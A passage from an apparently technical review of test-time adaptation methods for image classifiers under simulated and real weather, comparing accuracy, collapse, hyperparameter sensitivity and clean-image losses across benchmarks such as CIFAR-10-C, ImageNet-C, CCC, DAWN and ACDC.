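| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| with frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
| RoTTA | 82.3% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| with frozen teacher | 79.7% | 32.9% | 21.7% |
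| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |

Freezing the teacher prevented every collapse in this table, but it was much less effective at raising accuracy. On CCC-Medium, all three methods with a frozen teacher did slightly worse than replaced statistics, which involve no learning, and at least 10 points worse than RDumb. Sójka and colleagues point out two real drawbacks of RDumb, that its accuracy drops after every reset and that the reset interval is one more setting to choose. Even with those drops, RDumb labelled more images correctly in this test.

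A frozen teacher also limits how much the student can learn. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6%. On the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, ordinary CoTTA had by far the highest accuracy in the table. Even there it may not have been safe, because the share of images that the original model labelled correctly but the adapted model got wrong kept rising. In a test with 100 repetitions, a slowly changing teacher led after 20 but eventually fell behind the frozen one.

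A method can collapse because the images in a stream are difficult, as well as because the stream is long. CoTTA did not collapse over 1.5 million images of repeated ImageNet-C but did over the 7.5 million of CCC. ETA stayed more accurate than the unadapted model for all 7.5 million images of CCC-Easy but collapsed on CCC-Medium. Difficulty matters because harder images produce more wrong labels per update.

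### Batch size, learning rate and the choice of settings

When Sójka and colleagues reduced the batch size from 64 to 10, and the learning rate in proportion, CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence fell from 52.8% to 3.8%. EATA and RDumb each lost about seven points. Dip and Etemad found a similar weakness when testing one corruption at a time. ROID scored 43.8% on ImageNet-C with batches of 256 but only 22.1% with batches of four, barely above the unadapted model's 19.2%.

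The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can matter just as much. On repeated ImageNet-C, using ten times the usual rate lowered CoTTA's accuracy to 4.1% and RoTTA's from 13.2% to 0.2%. A frozen teacher kept CoTTA at 25.7%, but RoTTA still fell to 4.1%. AdaContrast with a frozen teacher was the least sensitive to the learning rate, with 36.3% accuracy at ten times the usual rate and 32.7% at fifty times.

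An operator would normally choose such settings by comparing accuracy on labelled images, but has no labels once the classifier is in use. Sójka and colleagues tested tuning the learning rate on one labelled benchmark and keeping it for the others. The best rate for CoTTA on repeated ImageNet-C gave 11.2% accuracy on repeated CIFAR-10-C, whereas a rate chosen with CIFAR-10-C's own labels gave 75.8%. Much of CoTTA's apparent failure on that stream was therefore due to its settings. The best probability for restoring original parameters also differed, at 10% for CIFAR-10-C and 0.01% for ImageNet-C.

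Different settings may also explain why some papers contradict each other. Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, but Sójka and colleagues measured its accuracy at 20.1% after three million. On CCC-Hard, with the same type of network, EATA's accuracy was 8.7% in Press and colleagues' test and 0.8% in Lim and colleagues'.

A setting tuned on one set of corruptions can perform poorly even on similar ones. Press and colleagues tried different weights for EATA's penalty on the four extra corruptions, and 100 worked best, giving 47.1% accuracy compared with 44.0% at the standard 2,000. On CCC-Hard, lowering the weight from 2,000 to 100 reduced accuracy from 8.7% to 3.8%.

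## Effects on clean and lightly degraded images

Most cameras take most of their pictures in clear or nearly clear weather, so a small loss of accuracy on those pictures can outweigh a large gain in dense fog. Adaptation can affect accuracy on them in three ways. A model may adapt to clear pictures even though they need no correction. It may adapt to fog so thin that the unadapted model is still accurate. Or it may adapt to bad weather and keep the changes after the weather clears.

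### Seventy-five conditions on CIFAR-10-C

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for conditions in which adaptation lowers accuracy. They used a wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities, for a total of 75 conditions with 10,000 images each. They used batches of 200 images and reset the model for each condition. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions for the unadapted model, replaced statistics, Tent, and their own version of EATA.

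| Severity | Unadapted | Statistics replaced | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Over all 75 conditions, Tent gained 13.3 points and the other two methods gained about 12.2 each. The 95% confidence intervals are 10.3 to 16.3 points for Tent and 9.4 to 15.1 for replaced statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that all three methods beat the unadapted model but that their ranking is uncertain. But the overlap of the intervals is weak evidence about the ranking, because all the methods were tested on the same 75 conditions. Comparing the methods condition by condition would be a better test.

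On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's average gain was 28.0 points under noise, 15.4 under blur, 8.4 under digital corruptions and 5.1 under weather. The weather corruptions in this dataset are mild, so the model had little accuracy to regain. Under the heavier weather corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent gained about as much as under noise.

Tent was less accurate than the unadapted model in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Replaced statistics and EATA also did worse than the unadapted model in those six, and in fog at severity 2. Most of these conditions were weather. Tent lowered accuracy in four of the 20 weather conditions, and the other two methods did so in five.

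The losses were small. Under the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with replaced statistics, 0.9 with EATA and 1.1 with Tent. In all the harmed conditions, the unadapted model already labelled at least 90% of the images correctly. Fog at severity 1 leaves about 83% of the contrast in these pictures, so there is little to correct. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that Tent did the most damage in these conditions because, besides replacing the statistics, it sharpens predictions that are already confident and mostly right. Under the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, sharpening raised accuracy from 63.7% with replaced statistics to 67.0%.

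EATA behaved almost exactly like replaced statistics, with an average difference of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering of images, but their settings suggest a more specific explanation. EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and a running average of earlier predictions is too high. If that average is spread evenly over C categories, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√C, which is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten.

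Guha Majumdar and Saha skipped images with a similarity above 0.05, the original paper's limit for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this limit would exclude nearly every image after the first batch. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* used a limit of 0.4 for CIFAR-10, and a penalty weight of 1 where the 2026 study used 2,000. With those settings and a different ResNet, EATA's average error over the 75 conditions was 19.7%, slightly better than Tent's 20.2%. The inactivity is therefore probably due to the settings and not a general property of EATA.

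### Batch size and a longer stream

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size in a test on severities 3 and 5 of six corruptions: fog, snow, low contrast, motion blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

| Images per batch | Unadapted | Statistics replaced | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.5% | 82.3% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| 128 | 68.5% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| 512 | 68.5% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 83.8% |

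Accuracy with replaced statistics and with EATA rose with every increase in batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. In seven of the 12, Tent was most accurate with batches of 128 and slightly worse with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but allow fewer updates, since 10,000 images make 313 batches of 32 but only 20 of 512. The experiment changed both at once, so the cause of Tent's decline is unclear.

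In another test, the model went through 256 batches of the same six corruptions at severity 5 without a reset. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 other batches in between. The second time, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on the noise and hardly changed on the blur. Accuracy with replaced statistics was identical both times, which suggests the test repeated the same images, so Tent may have benefited from adapting to them earlier.

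No method collapsed, but the stream was short. Even with 200 images per batch, it would contain about 51,000 images, compared with 7.5 million in a run of CCC, on which Tent did collapse. The stream also never returned to clear images, so it provides no evidence about forgetting.

Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that they used one dataset and one model, and that they kept no records of individual predictions, which might explain why a label changed. They did not test CoTTA or SAR. Their 75 conditions also leave out uncorrupted images, for which the mildest brightness change is the nearest substitute.

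### Why new statistics can lower accuracy

In clear weather, the stored mean and variance of each channel are already right, because training averaged them over a huge number of clear pictures. A batch gives only a rough estimate of the same values. Suppose a channel's average varies from one clear picture to the next with a standard deviation of s. The mean over n randomly chosen pictures then has a typical error of

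s / √n

The error is 0.35s for 8 pictures and 0.07s for 200, so a batch 25 times as large has a fifth of the error. The thousands of positions within each picture reduce the error less than their number suggests, because neighbouring positions show similar things.

Replacing the stored mean pays off only if the weather has moved the true mean by more than this error. If the shift is δ, the break-even batch size is

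n = s² / δ²

In the invented edge channel from earlier sections, dense fog lowers the mean from 2 to 1.2, so δ is 0.8. If s is 0.5, a single foggy picture gives a better estimate than the stored mean. In thin fog that lowers the mean by only 0.05, the break-even size is 100 pictures. A batch of 8 has a typical error of 0.18, more than three times the shift, while a batch of 200 has a typical error of 0.035, slightly better than the stored mean's 0.05. In clear weather δ is zero, and no batch is large enough to improve on the stored mean.

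The variances estimated from a batch also contain errors, and errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones. The mix of objects in the batch adds further error. A shuffled batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images contains 20 from each category on average, but the number typically differs from that by about four, which shifts the averages of channels in late layers that respond to particular objects. These errors may explain why accuracy fell by about one percentage point even with batches of 200.

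### Clean ImageNet photographs

Wang and colleagues found a more favourable result for Tent. With a ResNet-50 and shuffled batches of 64, it reached the lowest error for most corruptions "without increasing the error on the original data".

Results are less encouraging when only the normalization statistics are replaced. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected in much the same way as the original test images. Replacing the statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Accuracy also fell slightly on the original ImageNet test images because, they explain, the training averages still describe such pictures accurately. The new statistics did bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing calibration error on ImageNet-v2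 from 8.5% to 6.5%.

Schneider and colleagues varied the batch size on clean ImageNet images. With small batches, replacing the stored statistics lowered accuracy. As the batches grew, accuracy approached that of the unadapted model but did not exceed it, as the calculation for δ = 0 predicts.

These findings can be consistent with Tent's. Tent also learns from each batch, and over the roughly 780 batches of the ImageNet validation set it may recover the accuracy lost to rougher statistics. In the CIFAR-10-C study it had only 50 batches per condition.

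*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* supports the same conclusion with results on nearly clean images. Under the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C, an unadapted ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 74.4% for Tent. Resetting Tent after every batch of 64 images, which discarded what it had learned from earlier batches, lowered its accuracy to 73.5%.

A model's training also affects whether its statistics need replacing. Nado and colleagues tested an EfficientNet, another type of convolutional network, whose training had included 300 million extra pictures. New statistics lowered its accuracy even on ImageNet-C, as they did for the largest of the networks trained on Instagram pictures. Such a model may therefore be more accurate with its original statistics, even in visibly bad weather.

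### Light weather in ImageNet-C

Even at severity 1, the fog in ImageNet-C is as dense as the thickest fog in CIFAR-10-C. The same 2022 paper gives these accuracies for a ResNet-50 at severity 1:

| Method | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.6% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Statistics half replaced | 61.8% | 64.8% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Tent | 64.9% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 74.4% |
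| EATA | 66.4% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% |

Relative to a clean accuracy of 76.1%, Tent recovers 48% of the accuracy lost in snow, 34% in frost and 59% in fog. The shares calculated from Sreeram and colleagues' results at severity 5 are similar, at 51%, 34% and 64%. On ImageNet-C, adaptation therefore recovers a similar share of the lost accuracy in lighter and heavier weather.

Adaptation does harm only when the unadapted model has lost almost no accuracy, as in the thin fog of CIFAR-10-C. Neither benchmark includes fog lighter than its own severity 1, so it is unknown how thick fog must be before adaptation helps a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs.

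### When the sky clears

A model that keeps fog statistics in sunshine has the opposite error from an unadapted model in fog. In the edge channel, the fog statistics are a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. When the fog lifts and the edge of the road sign again has a value of 4, the layer outputs (4 − 1.2)/0.4 = 7, far above the 2 that later layers were trained on.

Schneider and colleagues tested this reverse case by running networks on clean images with normalization statistics computed from images with each type of corruption. The further a corruption had shifted the statistics, the more mistakes the network made. A method that computes new statistics for every batch avoids this problem as soon as a batch contains only clean images. Changes to γ and β persist until further updates or a reset undo them.

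*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* measured this lasting effect by adapting a ResNet-50 to a corruption at severity 5 and then testing it on the original validation images. When the model was reset before each new corruption, Tent's clean accuracy was consistently lower than before adaptation. Without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% after the first three corruptions, all of them noise. The loss of clean accuracy also grew with severity. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to the original with and without resets.

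The models continued to adapt while the researchers tested them on clean images, and so did the reference model, which had never been exposed to corrupted images. Comparing them isolates the effect of the earlier bad weather but doesn't measure any harm from adapting to clean images. A model that had lost accuracy on clean images could also recover during the test, so its accuracy just after the weather clears could be lower than the reported average.

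*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides another, indirect test. It runs models through the standard sequence of corruptions, in which brightness comes right after fog. Brightened images are the closest in the sequence to clean ones, and before reaching them the model has adapted to 500,000 images of noise, blur and bad weather. In the table, only Tent is reset for each corruption.

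| Method, severity 5 | ResNet-50: fog | Brightness | Calibration error, brightness | ViT-Base: fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 21.9% | 58.7% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Statistics replaced | 50.5% | 65.9% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Tent, reset each time | 57.7% | 67.1% | 2.9% | 64.4% | 75.2% |
| CoTTA | 47.7% | 51.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| SAR | 53.3% | 63.7% | 7.0% | 66.0% | 76.1% |
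| EATA | 59.5% | 67.1% | 10.4% | 70.1% | 77.4% |
| EATA-C | 60.4% | 67.0% | 3.2% | 74.0% | 78.9% |

CoTTA more than doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy in fog, but on the bright pictures that came next, the adapted model was seven percentage points less accurate than the unadapted one. The gap was almost 16 points for the transformer, even though CoTTA restores some of the original parameters at every step. EATA caused no such loss of accuracy, but it made the model's confidence less reliable, with a calibration error of 10.4% on bright pictures, compared with 2.3% for the unadapted ResNet-50.

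EATA-C, the new method in the paper, largely corrects this. It trains a randomly thinned version of the network to match the full network's predictions, and lowers the model's confidence on images that the two versions label differently.

### EATA's penalty on important changes

EATA protects clean accuracy by making some changes to the model more costly than others. It adds this penalty to the entropy it minimizes:

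R = Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a γ or β parameter, θᵢ° is its original value, and ωᵢ measures its importance for clean images. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the penalty if its importance is 4, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. The model can therefore still adapt to fog, but mainly by changing parameters that matter little for clean images.

To find the importances, EATA lets the original model label a small set of clean images and treats these labels as correct. For each image it computes how strongly the classification loss responds to a small change in each parameter. It squares these gradients and averages them over the images:

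ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the loss on one image and Q is the number of images. EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation begins. The standard number of images is 2,000, but results were already stable with 300.

The penalty lowers accuracy in bad weather very little. At severity 5, a ResNet-50 scored 60.1% in fog without the penalty (as ETA), 59.9% with it, and 59.7% with it and no resets. In snow, the corresponding scores were 51.9%, 51.4% and 51.1%. In the 2024 paper's tests on a transformer, adding the penalty to EATA-C raised average accuracy slightly, from 65.3% to 65.9%.

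The main difficulty is obtaining the clean images. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* proposes picking them out of the incoming stream with a program that detects unusual inputs. Press and colleagues pointed out that the public code instead uses clean ImageNet validation images, which a deployed model is not supposed to have. In their own tests, they computed the importances from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, so the EATA results on CCC show how the method performs without those clean images. In practice, a developer could compute the importances before release and distribute them with the model. The importances are one number for each γ and β and reveal much less about the training data than the images would.

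### Deciding when not to adapt

Whether to adapt all the time depends on how often the weather is bad. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, new statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy in dense fog by 23.8 points. Nado and colleagues measured a loss of 3.7 points on ordinary photographs. If p is the share of foggy pictures and the rest are clear, constant replacement increases the total number of correct labels only if

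23.8p > 3.7(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 13%. A camera with dense fog in 5% of its pictures would gain 1.2 points overall from the foggy ones and lose 3.5 from the others. The two figures come from different test sets, so the threshold is only a rough guide, and an operator may care more about mistakes in fog than about mistakes in sunshine.

Mixing the training statistics with those of the batch can reduce the loss. If the training statistics count as 16 images, a batch of 8 gets a third of the weight, and the error it introduces in clear weather falls from 0.35s to 0.12s. But in fog, the same mixture leaves two thirds of the shift uncorrected. Larger batches make this trade-off much smaller. The half-replaced statistics in the severity 1 table come from mixing the statistics of batches of 256 equally with the training values. At severity 5, this mixture gave 48.5% accuracy in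 fog, about the same as the 47.8% that Sreeram and colleagues measured with fully replaced statistics and batches of 64.

A system can also pool statistics over many batches. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average works nearly as well as statistics from the full set of images, even when the images arrive one at a time. Nado and colleagues kept the statistics from the first batch of 500 images for all later batches of the same corruption and lost very little accuracy. Both approaches reduce the random error on clear images, but they respond late when fog arrives or lifts.

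*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes another option, which is to adapt only after detecting a shift. Unlike Tent, the method tries to match the distribution of prediction entropies on new images to the distribution on images like the training data. A running statistical test, set up as a series of bets that the entropies have changed, guides the updates. If they haven't changed, the bets bring no profit and the model barely changes.

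The paper illustrates the idea with an artificial problem, in which a classifier separates two groups of numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The classifier has one adjustable parameter, ω, whose best value for the original data is zero. When the test data came from the same distributions, entropy matching kept ω close to zero, while the value that minimizes entropy was far from zero. When 1 was added to every test number, entropy matching restored almost all the original accuracy.

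Fog is harder to handle than a uniform shift because dense fog makes some pictures ambiguous, and a well-calibrated model should be less certain about them. Matching the model's entropies to those from clear weather could therefore make it overconfident. This method also needs a record of entropies on clean images, and the unadapted model will label some foggy pictures before any detection method detects the fog. NOTE's channel-by-channel test also leaves part of the fog's effect uncorrected in late layers.

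An operator can also keep a copy of the original model and return to it when the weather improves. The copy is small for methods that change only normalization layers. Schneider and colleagues count about 53,000 γ and β parameters in a ResNet-50, or 0.2% of its 25.6 million parameters. The stored means and variances add the same number of values. CoTTA changes all the parameters, so it needs a complete second copy.

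Storing the clean copy does not affect accuracy in fog, but switching at the wrong moment does. Entropy is a poor guide to when to switch, because adaptation trains the model to make confident predictions whether or not they are right. The distance between the current channel statistics and the stored ones is a safer signal, since it does not depend on the predicted labels. Using the clean copy in dense fog loses more than 20 points of accuracy, while using new statistics in clear weather loses perhaps one to four. When conditions are doubtful, adapting therefore usually risks less accuracy, as long as the method does not collapse. Periodic resets and averaging with the original parameters also limit forgetting, but neither depends on whether the weather has cleared.

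### The cost of training on corrupted images

Training on corrupted images can lower clean accuracy too. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) retrained three networks on small sets of CIFAR-10 images. One set was clean, and each of the other eight contained noise, rotation or two such changes combined. They then tested all the networks on clean images.

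| Network | Clean accuracy after training on clean pictures | After training on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.1% | 90.0% to 91.3% |
| VGG-19 | 94.9% | 88.7% to 92.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 81.9% to 84.2% |

The ResNet-50 lost 7 to 9 points on clean pictures, far more than the losses from adapting to clear images. It also became less accurate on average over all 69 clean and corrupted test sets, although its accuracy varied less between sets. AlexNet lost at most about two points on clean pictures and became more accurate on average.

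These figures probably overstate the usual loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Dai and Berleant used only 500 pictures in each training set and did not mix clean pictures with corrupted ones, although developers normally can. Their corruptions also did not include fog, snow or other weather. The loss from training on corrupted pictures persists whenever the model is used on clear ones, whereas an operator can switch adaptation off. But a model with fixed parameters does not depend on the size or mix of its batches, and forgetting and collapse cannot occur during use.

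## Evidence from real weather and vehicles on the road

Tests on real photographs can show whether the simulated results hold in real weather. They measure the accuracy lost to weather and the accuracy regained through adaptation less precisely than simulated tests do, because the clear-weather photographs used for comparison usually show different streets and often come from different cameras.

### Errors on photographs of fog, snow and rain

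In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) tested classifiers on DAWN, a collection of 1,000 road photographs taken in severe fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. DAWN's labels are boxes drawn around objects, so the researchers cropped each boxed object and classified it with a ResNet-50. The network was trained on ImageNet and then on clear-weather crops from BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes.

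This ResNet-50 mislabelled 5.3% of the clear-weather test crops from BDD100K. On DAWN it mislabelled 26.3% of the crops in fog, 21.5% in snow, 16.1% in rain and 30.3% in sandstorms. The error rates in fog and snow are about as high as those of an unadapted network at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C (26.0% and 25.1%), which also has few categories.

Weather may not explain the whole increase. DAWN has no clear-weather photographs, so the 5.3% comes from BDD100K, which also supplied the network's training crops. DAWN's cameras, roads and vehicles may differ from BDD100K's, and the network might make more mistakes on them even in clear weather.

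Two assumptions give a rough limit on the effect of these other differences. The first is that they raise the error by the same amount in every kind of weather, and the second is that rain never makes an object easier to recognise. The differences then account for at most 10.8 points, the gap between DAWN's rain crops and the clear BDD100K crops. Fog would lower accuracy by 10 to 21 points, snow by 5 to 16, and rain by 0 to 11. The first assumption is doubtful, because DAWN's foggy and rainy pictures don't show the same roads either.

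BDD100K includes rain and snow pictures from the same collection as its clear ones, and on these the error rose only from 5.8% in clear weather to 7.4%. (Saikia and colleagues give two slightly different clear errors, 5.3% and 5.8%, in separate tables.) They attribute the small increase to the mild weather in BDD100K. Dense fog hardly appears there. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than 100 rainy and fewer than 20 foggy images among the BDD100K pictures with a label for every pixel. The BDD100K results therefore show that ordinary bad weather can raise a classifier's error only slightly, though the results on DAWN suggest that severe weather raises it a lot.

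As with cropped traffic signs, both losses are probably larger for a complete system, since people can only draw boxes around objects they can see. Saikia and colleagues also trained a detection program, which has to find the objects itself, and scored it by average precision, a measure that combines finding, locating and naming objects. On BDD100K it scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Snow lowered the detection score by about 15%, even though it had little effect on how accurately objects were named once someone had found them.

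### How well simulated weather predicts real weather

If simulated weather is a good guide to real weather, a network that does better on ImageNet-C should also do better on DAWN. Saikia and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50. The first had standard training, the second was also trained on images distorted by AugMix and DeepAugment, and the third averaged the predictions of two such networks.

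Saikia and colleagues designed the fourth, which averages two specialized models. One was trained further on noise and blur, which affect fine detail, and the other on changes in contrast, which affect broad areas of a picture, as fog does. In the table, the ImageNet-C scores are corruption errors relative to AlexNet, and the DAWN figures are ordinary error rates.

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C: all 15 (mCE) | Snow | Fog | DAWN: all four | Snow | Fog | Rain |
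|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 78 | 66 | 23.5% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 16.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 58 | 54 | 16.4% | 13.6% | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| Two such networks | 51.9 | 57 | 53 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| Two specialists | 47.9 | 57 | 53 | 14.5% | 10.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |

Training with AugMix and DeepAugment lowered both mCE and the mean DAWN error by 30%, and the specialists lowered both by about 38%. A match this exact must be partly luck, because only four related networks were compared, but the networks rank in the same order on both tests.

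Simulated and real results agree less well for individual types of weather. The specialists scored the same as the pair of ordinary networks in simulated snow and fog, but in real snow they reduced the error from 13.5% to 10.6%. The standard ResNet-50 makes more mistakes in snow than in fog on ImageNet-C, while the reverse is true on DAWN. This may be because ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, whereas real fog hides distant vehicles first. DAWN's fog may also be more severe than its snow. On this evidence, ImageNet-C is a fair guide to which networks will be more robust, but a poor guide to which weather will cause the most errors.

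It also gives little information about changes other than weather. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints, the standard network's error was 72.3%, compared with 72.4% after training with AugMix and DeepAugment. Saikia and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, who concluded that larger training sets improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images but still leave it far below accuracy on familiar ones. A classifier in a car driven through fog in a new country has to handle both the fog and the unfamiliar roads.

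### How real the simulations look

Newer tools produce much more convincing weather than the programs behind ImageNet-C. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear daytime pictures from ACDC. Two were libraries of fixed rules, broadly similar to the ImageNet-C programs, and four were generative models that edit pictures following written instructions.

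Three AI models that can interpret images compared each edited picture with the original and accepted the edit only if the weather looked convincing and the objects in the scene were otherwise unchanged. They accepted pictures from the best generative tool about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult. The models also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and for most conditions they accepted pictures from the leading generative tools at least as often as real ones.

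Ruck and colleagues have not yet checked these verdicts against human ones. Two of the three judges came from OpenAI and Google, which also made two of the four generative tools, so the judges may have been biased towards a familiar style. Ruck and colleagues also used the features of two other networks to measure how close the edited pictures were to real bad-weather pictures, a check that does not depend on the judges.

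How realistic a simulated picture looks does not determine whether it affects a classifier the way real weather does. Assion and colleagues make this point about training data, where they care more about whether simulated and real pictures produce similar responses inside the network than about visual realism.

For *WeatherBench*, Guan, Song and colleagues (2025) created physical weather in front of a camera, using rain, snow and haze machines at outdoor scenes with no moving objects and almost no wind. They photographed each scene clear, ran one machine, photographed it again, and waited for the scene to recover before running the next. Haze came last because it takes longest to disperse. After discarding pairs in which something had moved, they had 42,002 matched pictures taken by day and night. These pictures provide the control that DAWN lacks, and the light in them passes through real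 droplets and particles. However, haze from a machine near the camera isn't the same as fog along a whole street.

Guan and colleagues used the pairs to test 15 programs that clean pictures, but did not test classifiers. They scored each cleaned picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio against the clear one, where higher is better. The best scores were 37.1 decibels in rain, 30.0 in snow and 24.4 in haze. The program that did best in rain scored 13.8 in haze, the worst result of the 15. DDA was similarly uneven between noise and fog on ImageNet-C.

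### Training on simulated weather

Training on simulated weather helps networks in real weather, though the benefit depends on the simulation. Ruck and colleagues review several examples. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on street scenes with simulated fog that thickens with distance, and it became better at labelling real foggy scenes. Networks trained on rendered rain improved in real rain. In another study, training on driving scenes from an image generator improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays of rain or fog helped little and sometimes made detection worse.

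Assion and colleagues, who worked at the company neurocat, created a large public set for this purpose. They selected 1,820 daytime pictures from BDD100K in fair weather and made 35 versions of each, 63,700 in all. The versions cover seven effects at five strengths:

- an overcast sky
- dense fog
- sun glare with shadows
- rain streaks
- wet streets, with drops on the lens at the two highest strengths
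- puddles
- a combination of rain effects

A second network estimates the distance to each part of the scene, so the fog can thicken and blur with distance and the wet road can reflect the right objects. The effects rarely hide an object completely, so the pictures can keep their original labels.

Assion and colleagues trained segmentation networks further on these simulated pictures, which improved the networks' results on real rain from ACDC. To predict which simulated pictures would help most, they measured how close each simulated set was to real weather in a network's features. The gain tended to be larger when the two were closer. One of their measures, the Fréchet inception distance, treats the features of each set as a bell-shaped distribution and compares the two distributions. For a single feature, this is the distance Schneider and colleagues used to estimate errors without labels,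 except that they divided it by the training variance.

In the invented edge channel, real fog has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and clear pictures are at a squared distance of 1 from it. Simulated fog with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would be at a squared distance of 0.1, so it would probably make better training material. A developer can compute these distances with unlabelled photographs of the real weather. The same photographs could also be used for adaptation, so the two approaches are competing uses of the same data.

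### Replaced statistics on real photographs

Saikia and colleagues also tried the simplest form of adaptation on DAWN. They recomputed the batch normalization statistics from all the crops in each test set and then classified those same crops, as Schneider and colleagues had done on ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C mCE: unadapted | Statistics replaced | DAWN error: unadapted | Statistics replaced |
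|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 62.2 | 23.5% | 16.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 45.4 | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Two such networks | 51.9 | 44.7 | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Two specialists | 47.9 | 41.2 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

New statistics removed 29% of the standard network's errors on DAWN, compared with a 19% reduction in mCE on ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that the method works outside simulations. With the clear BDD100K crops as the reference, the standard network regained 6.7 of the 18.2 points it had lost, or 37%, compared with 31% on ImageNet-C.

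The 37% share is approximate. It includes sandstorms, and some of the gain may come from correcting for DAWN's cameras and scenes rather than its weather. Both corrections might be useful to an operator, but combining them makes the result a weaker test of adaptation to weather. The procedure also used every crop in a set before labelling the first one, whereas a camera on the road would have to rely on pictures it had already taken.

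Better training again left less accuracy for adaptation to recover. On DAWN, the network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment regained 24% of the accuracy it had lost, and the specialists regained 21%. Before adaptation, the AugMix and DeepAugment network had an error of 16.4%, slightly lower than the standard network's error after adaptation. Combining better training with adaptation worked best, as it did on ImageNet-C.

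### Driving scenes labelled pixel by pixel

Most tests of adaptation in real weather use semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, rather than classification of whole images. The usual test starts with a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in mostly fair weather, and adapts it to ACDC. ACDC has about 4,000 labelled images, split equally among fog, night, rain and snow.

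The score is the mean intersection over union, which is calculated for each category and then averaged. For one category, it is the number of pixels the network correctly gives that label, divided by the number that have the label in the network's output, the true labelling or both. If 100 pixels show a car and the network labels 80 pixels "car", 60 of them correctly, the score for cars is 60/(100 + 80 − 60), or 50%. Missed objects and false detections both lower the score, so a gain of one point here doesn't mean the same as one point of classification accuracy.

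CoTTA, which uses an averaged teacher and randomly restores parameters, was first tested on real weather in this setting. The model was SegFormer-B5, a transformer with one batch normalization layer and layer normalization nearly everywhere else. It received 400 unlabelled images from each condition, one at a time, in the order fog, night, rain, snow. It went through this sequence ten times without a reset, for a total of 16,000 images.

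| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 69.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 57.8% | 56.7% |
| Statistics replaced | 62.3% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
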